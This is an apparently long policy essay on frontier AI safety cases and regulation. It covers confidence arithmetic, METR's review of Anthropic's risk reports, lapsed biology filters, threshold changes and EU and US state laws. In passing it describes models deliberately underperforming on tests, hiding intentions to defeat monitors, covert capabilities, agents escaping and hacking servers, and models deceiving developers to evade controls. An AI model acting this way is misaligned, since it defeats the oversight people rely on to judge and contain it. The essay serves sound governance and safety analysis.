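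Next, the developer has to show that its tests measured the model's full ability. Suppose the model solves ten of the 50 tasks with good tools and several attempts at each. The developer needs evidence that specialists could not have got it to solve many more, and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

The result must also leave a margin, because people will find better ways to use the model after its release. The developer has decided in advance to drop its claim if the model can solve half the tasks. Better tools and instructions raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points, so the developer expects this model to reach 35% at most.

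Three months after release, an outside researcher connects the model to a program for analysing software and gives it 20 attempts at each task. The model then solves 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%. The developer's tests had not shown the model's full ability, and the margin was too small. The scenarios and tasks may still be sound, but the case depended on all four claims being true.

Given the new result, the developer no longer has a good argument that novices can't break into companies with the model's help, though the result doesn't show that they will. The developer could withdraw the model or argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, but that argument would require new evidence.

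### Four claims at 90%

Before that result, reviewers might have been 90% confident in each of the four claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The remaining 34% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a disaster, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad. To reach 90% for the whole case, the reviewers would need about 97.4% confidence in each claim.

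The claims in a real case are seldom independent. If they tend to fail in the same circumstances, the chance that all four hold is higher than 66%, and can be as high as 90%. If each fails in different circumstances, the chance can be as low as 60%, because the four 10% chances of failure add up to 40%.

| Confidence in each of four claims | Lowest possible for the whole | If independent | Highest possible |
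|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

A cautious reviewer can therefore add up the doubts and use the lowest figure, which needs no assumption about dependence. At high levels of confidence, this figure is only slightly lower than the alternatives.

Dependence matters more when a developer relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose two monitoring systems each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their failures are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its intentions well enough to defeat both, and each system's overall failure rate is still 10%, the chance that both fail rises to about 5.3%.

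A safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and leaves the decision-maker to guess how likely the claim is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses this problem by applying Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and complete. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and estimate how strongly to believe each claim.

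Putting numbers on confidence was hard, according to the paper, but trying to do so improved the case. Reviewers can use the numbers to decide which doubts to investigate first. If they are 99% confident in each of three independent claims and 70% confident in a fourth, their confidence that all four are true is about 68%. Raising confidence in the weakest claim to 90% would increase that figure to about 87%, while making one of the others certain would add less than a percentage point.

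To make the estimates easier to reproduce, the paper also tried using language models as a panel of experts who give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. This makes the estimates cheaper but not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar text may well miss the same things.

### A case that rested on 16 employees

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The part on automated research considers the risk that a model able to do the work of whole teams of scientists might upset the balance of power between countries, or speed up AI development too much for anyone to manage. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

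Anthropic's tests no longer gave this argument much support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. It scored 0.613 on another, where Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company was also tracking the pace of improvement across its models, but said it had low confidence in the result.

The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. They said the model could not manage a vague task over a week and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

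METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this". The lowest answer on the staff survey form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%. The form also described the survey as one of the company's main ways of ruling the capability in or out, and a heading over the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

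Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that people may feel less free to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no, according to the summary of the original review by METR (2026).

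METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%.

The most important criticism was that the case had left out a hazard. Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

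METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the case. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use becomes available only after release, which would have been too late if the model had been dangerous.

The review began on March 6, and METR published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. It also made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

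### Eight claims and a missing filter

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, sets out eight numbered claims about the risk that a model might do serious harm on its own initiative, with a list of limitations. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm while hiding what they are doing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that many of the other claims would fail if this one did, as Anthropic acknowledges. A single hidden ability could therefore defeat more than one of Anthropic's safeguards.

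Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The company raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, partly because it was uncertain about its own argument.

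The August report also undermined part of the February report. Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", partly because of filters that block dangerous biology questions and checks on the people exempt from them. It then discovered that the filters had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, and revised the rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

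The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic looked for harm by having another Claude model read everything people had typed in these chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

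February's case failed because of an ordinary fact about Anthropic's own systems, not because anyone's understanding of biology changed between the two reports. Anthropic could have checked that fact, which an outside reviewer had no way of knowing.

### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company released its newest model on November 9, 2026, under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached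 CB-2.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific projects, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage project said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

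The estimated time needed without the model was nearly 80% higher than for Opus 5.5, but feasibility stayed low. Whether the model is close to the threshold depends on which of these measures counts for more, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear how much higher a number would have crossed it.

He agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2. But each new model does a little better than the last, and he is not convinced that such tests would reveal in advance when someone will overcome the remaining weaknesses and the danger will rise sharply.

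A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a project requires a model to complete four steps, and the model succeeds at three of them 95% of the time and the fourth only 10% of the time. Its average score is 74%, but it completes the whole project just 9% of the time. If a new model, or a clever user of the old one, raises the weak step to 90%, the average rises to 94% and the completion rate to 77%. A developer that watched only the average would see a modest improvement. Testing the weak step separately would be better, but the developer first has to know which step is weak.

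Anthropic has become less confident that its models remain below the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it called this judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September it made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic has also narrowed the threshold. In February it was the ability to "significantly help" moderately well-resourced groups develop weapons of this kind. By August it was the ability to functionally substitute for scarce experts. In June the company had written that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the February threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same harm.

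### Hazards that nobody listed

An assurance case can be no better than its author's list of hazards. If nobody knows what a technology might do, the case may only document the author's confidence. An offshore operator can use decades of records to estimate how often pipelines leak. No such records exist for the claim that a list of AI threat scenarios is complete enough, so a reviewer who gives that claim a 90% probability is mostly guessing.

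Anthropic's reports partly support this objection. In February the company rated the risk from novel biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, but admitted that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of how AI would help. It therefore could not show that its test tasks represented the right scenarios. Anthropic is probably not the only developer with this problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI as immature, and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

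The August report claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", and Mowshowitz rejects this more firmly than any other claim in the report. Anthropic lists eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He replies that handling eight dangers Anthropic has prepared for gives little assurance about a ninth. The list also covers only intentional harm by the model, not honest mistakes or careless work. Yet he thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

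One reply is that a written case at least exposes its assumptions, as Rushby argued for safety cases in general. Anthropic had written that it was ruling out full automation, so METR could object that it had overlooked partial automation. Mowshowitz could attack the claim about threat modelling because it had a number and a heading. This helps with hazards that somebody outside the company can think of, but not with those that nobody has imagined.

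Defenders also argue that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic accepted that burden in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8, but the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been from 2 to 3. The company adopted the safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. The EPA, by contrast, had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a test.

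Developers can also revise a case, unlike a one-off approval. Anthropic agreed to correct its account of the survey after METR's review, and it changed its biology rating when it learned about the missing filters. If developers keep doing this, their reports could become something like the provisional rules that Sabel and colleagues recommend. But developers can revise their thresholds too, and Mowshowitz expects them to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

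These replies work best when someone other than the developer can reject the case, as Britain's offshore regulator can. METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's argument but could not delay a model's release, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months when the review appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

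## AI laws that oblige developers to look for risks, 2023–2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report at Anthropic's invitation, but the European Union and California now require some of the work behind such a report. Legislators cannot list everything future models will be able to do, so they have mostly told developers to look for dangers themselves, write down how they do it, and report certain accidents.

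The first attempts included an October 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, but the governor vetoed it. The table shows the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

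| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must investigate | Four named risks, and others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | As in California | Nothing |
| Must write | A safety framework and a report on each model | The same, in public | The same, in public | Nothing |
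| Must report incidents within | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | No duty |
| Outside checks | External evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Government tests, if the developer agrees |
| Who judges | The developer, then the European Commission | The state attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office | Nobody |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

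### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this class. Since August 2025, developers of new models in the class have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not say how much testing is enough, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

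Companies that sign must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, using sources such as research literature and records of past incidents. Some of their tests must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected. This duty to search comes closer than any other rule in the table to requiring research into hazards nobody has named. But it is hard to enforce, because no one can say how much searching is enough.

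The developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that amounts to a short safety case, explaining why the model's risk falls within that level and what would undermine the explanation. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. In August 2026, it gained the power to impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so outsiders can raise a risk that the developer missed.

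### California and New York

California's law has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use, normally every three months.

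The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of people, as with air pollution, and any danger that nobody could have foreseen.

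New York's law was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers' safety protocols to be reasonable. Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 the state replaced it with a text modelled on California's, which dropped the reasonableness standard. Her objection was fair to companies that wanted to know what the law required, but a legislature that does not understand a risk can't be very specific about how to control it.

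Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by a levy on large developers. The office can write rules and demand further kinds of information. From 2028 it must also report every year on incidents and recommend any changes the law needs. California's Department of Technology will advise each year on which models and companies the law should cover, but it does not have to reconsider which harms count. New York's arrangement is closer to the provisional rules that Sabel and colleagues recommend.

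### What counts as an incident

In both states, a developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe of the kind defined above. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

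Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses, although offshore regulators learned a great deal from them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, and nobody is known to have been hurt. California's law may have required a report, depending on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself rather than Hugging Face and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe, both of which are arguable.

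An incident report in California needs only a date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to find the root cause, and the state has no duty to warn other developers who might face the same danger. New York's office could also require information after an incident. The EU's code calls for more detail, including what the developer knows about the chain of events. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is injured.

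There is little public evidence yet on how well reporting works. California keeps individual reports confidential and does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. For now, outsiders depend on what developers choose to disclose, such as Anthropic's admission that its biology filters were missing.

Employees are another possible source of information. California bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so the provision might not protect an employee in the position Korbak describes, dismissed over communications with METR. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

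### One discovery under two laws

Suppose a developer sells a model in Europe and California, and concludes in its reports that the model could not attack industrial equipment without an expert directing it. Two months later, one of its engineers gives the model a new software tool and finds that the model can now take over the pumps in a simulated water plant on its own. No one has been hurt, and the finding is not known outside the company.

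In California, this discovery is not an incident, so the 15-day deadline does not apply. The company must do whatever it promised in its own framework to do when a model crosses a threshold. It has to publish a new report only if it releases a new or substantially modified model, and it explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If staff use the model, the discovery might appear in the next quarterly summary. The company may be able to say nothing, but it can't keep telling the public that the model is incapable of such attacks, because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

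In Europe, the discovery undermines the argument in the company's report to the AI Office. Under the code, the company has to reassess the risk and update the report. If it no longer considers the risk acceptable, it also has to add safeguards or restrict the model. The Commission would then have the new information and could order its own tests. As in California, though, much depends on the company, which decides whether the change is material.

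If a hacker then used the model to shut off a town's water, causing $200 million of damage but no injuries, the developer would have at most five days to file a first report under the European rules. In California, it would probably not have to report the incident, since the damage is well below $1 billion.

Under either law, the company would have avoided some trouble if the engineer had never tried the new tool. The European code reduces this advantage by requiring continued testing. California requires only the testing that a developer's own framework promises, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. In California, a company that would lose $50 million by delaying a release to finish its promised tests would save money by breaking the promise, unless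 the damage to its reputation cost more.

### Who decides what is enough

Critics of the state laws most often object that developers write their own standards. SB 53 does not prescribe any, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. It requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, points out that a company could lawfully publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing to manage them. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of the framework.

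The law requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic has narrowed its threshold for biological weapons.

Defenders reply that nobody yet knows what the right standards are. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Once a company's framework is public, outsiders can compare it with other companies' and point out what is missing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points to signs of agreement on this approach in several American states and abroad.

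NIH's detailed rules for recombinant DNA were soon outdated and hard to change, which supports those who defend letting developers choose their own methods. But many of the safety files that European chemical companies compiled themselves were poor, which supports the critics. Letting developers choose their methods is reasonable while the science is unsettled, but it increases the need for someone else to check the results.

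An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026, requires yearly independent audits of whether leading developers comply with their own frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law firm Akerman had observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify such compliance.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects that no licensing or recognised standards exist for such auditors, so their findings could be inconsistent or meaningless. This is a serious problem for the first few years, though requiring audits by law may lead people to develop the standards.

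In an audit of this kind, the auditor compares the company's conduct with the framework and has no duty to ask what else might go wrong. The audit would therefore be good at finding a safeguard that the company promised and forgot to switch on, but it would not find a hazard that the framework left out.

### Washington's voluntary tests

The main federal measure, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

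A developer faces no penalty for refusing the tests, which cover only one kind of danger. But they may produce more new knowledge about that danger than the state laws do, because government specialists know things about attackers that developers don't. California's officials mainly receive summaries of what a company already found.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties varying by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. They were still arguing about who should run the safety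 tests and had not published a text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Six designs

Some proposals for future rules would generate research into risks that nobody yet understands, while others would mainly give officials information that developers already have.

| Design | Does it produce new knowledge? | Does it reward looking? | Can it be revised? |
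|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the company, not the model | Depends on the duties attached | Depends on the duties attached | Yes, and who is covered seldom needs revising |
| Supervisors with wide discretion | Yes, if they can order tests | Only if they penalise companies that don't look | Yes, quickly |
| A broad duty of care | Indirectly | Yes, if courts treat a failure to test as careless | Yes, but case by case |
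| Licensing | Yes, about the risks on the list | Strongly | Yes, if the regulator can withdraw a licence |
| Pre-release tests by a standards body | Yes, about the risks on the list | Weakly while voluntary, strongly if compulsory | Yes, perhaps every three months |
| Wait, and rely on liability | Only if somebody else pays for research | Only if the company could pay for the harm | Yes, until people depend on the technology |

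### Companies and their supervisors

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as businesses rather than regulate particular models or uses. They think one of the main tasks of such regulation, perhaps the most important for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. A rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training is a poor way to do this. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but its training almost certainly used too little computing for SB 1047 to cover it.

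The amount of computing used to train a model is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, almost all their computing might count as training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. This would cover dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee, as well as models still in training, when dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. A small company that discovered a cheap way to build a dangerous model would not be covered, at least until it grew. California and New York use both kinds of trigger, so most of their duties apply only to a rich company that has also trained a large enough model.

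In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervisors, officials with powers to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. This discretion is risky because supervisors can have real power with little oversight. Wills would therefore allow supervision only where its aim is important enough to justify the risk, and where supervision could achieve that aim but no other kind of regulation could. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

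When neither developers nor regulators understand the risks well, supervision is especially useful because supervisors can respond to new information without waiting for anyone to amend a law. In the water plant example, a supervisor who heard about the new tool could ask the other developers the next day whether their models could do the same. But supervisors need to know enough to ask good questions and be independent enough to press for answers. Norway's offshore regulator had expertise and legal powers, and auditors still found that it had relied too much on what companies told it.

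A broad duty of care, like the one in the Senate negotiations, gives courts the discretion instead. Such a duty can cover a hazard that no legislator thought of, but a company learns what the duty required only after a court has ruled, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

### Licences and tests before release

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal AI agency modelled on the FAA, with the power to block a model's release from the start. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside audits covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Coin Insider quotes his view that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards.

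Like REACH, such a rule would give developers a strong reason to produce evidence, since they could not sell a model without it. But the evidence would cover only the four listed dangers, and passing the review might discourage a company from looking for others. If someone discovered another danger later, the power to reverse a release would help, except with models whose weights anyone can download and keep.

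In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that advances are outpacing people's understanding of the technology, and that nobody knows for sure what will happen.

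Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months. It would also look for signs of deception and for attempts by models to get around their safeguards. If necessary, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

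Fortune (2026) reported that the leaders of several technology companies, including Microsoft, had endorsed the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar plan.

*We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, from the blog Tech Trenches, objects that companies would pay for the body and help design its first tests, while tests made without their help would come only "eventually". It cites research by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 in which FINRA had punished investment bankers. None concerned advice on a public merger or a registered share offering. The post proposes that taxpayers fund the body and that it hire its own engineers and write its own tests from the beginning.

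Industry can fund research without controlling it. Carmakers pay half the Health Effects Institute's core costs but do not choose its studies, and New York's levy is compulsory. Letting companies help to write the tests is a more serious problem, because they will tend to include the dangers they already know how to measure. The tests may then confirm those dangers but miss any the companies have not found.

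Thirty days is also too short for a trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory, which takes many months. A standards body could run only quicker tests before a release, so it would also need a permanent research programme to find out whether those tests predict real harm. A review just before release also comes late for models that employees have already used for months, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

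### Waiting for evidence

Others would rather wait, arguing that rules written too early will aim at the wrong things and that ordinary law already punishes people who do harm. The executive order reflects part of this view. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" that would "stifle this innovation" and directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. The o1-mini case also supports their argument, because a threshold that seemed sensible when legislators wrote SB 1047 had a large gap before it could take effect.

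But liability gives companies less reason to investigate harms too large for them to pay for, and a catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth. Proof is also difficult if victims must show which model helped an attacker and what its developer should have known.

Waiting to regulate strictly works only if evidence emerges in the meantime, and little emerged about industrial chemicals when hardly anyone had to produce it. People who want better evidence before they accept strict rules therefore have a good reason to support requiring AI developers to test and report now.
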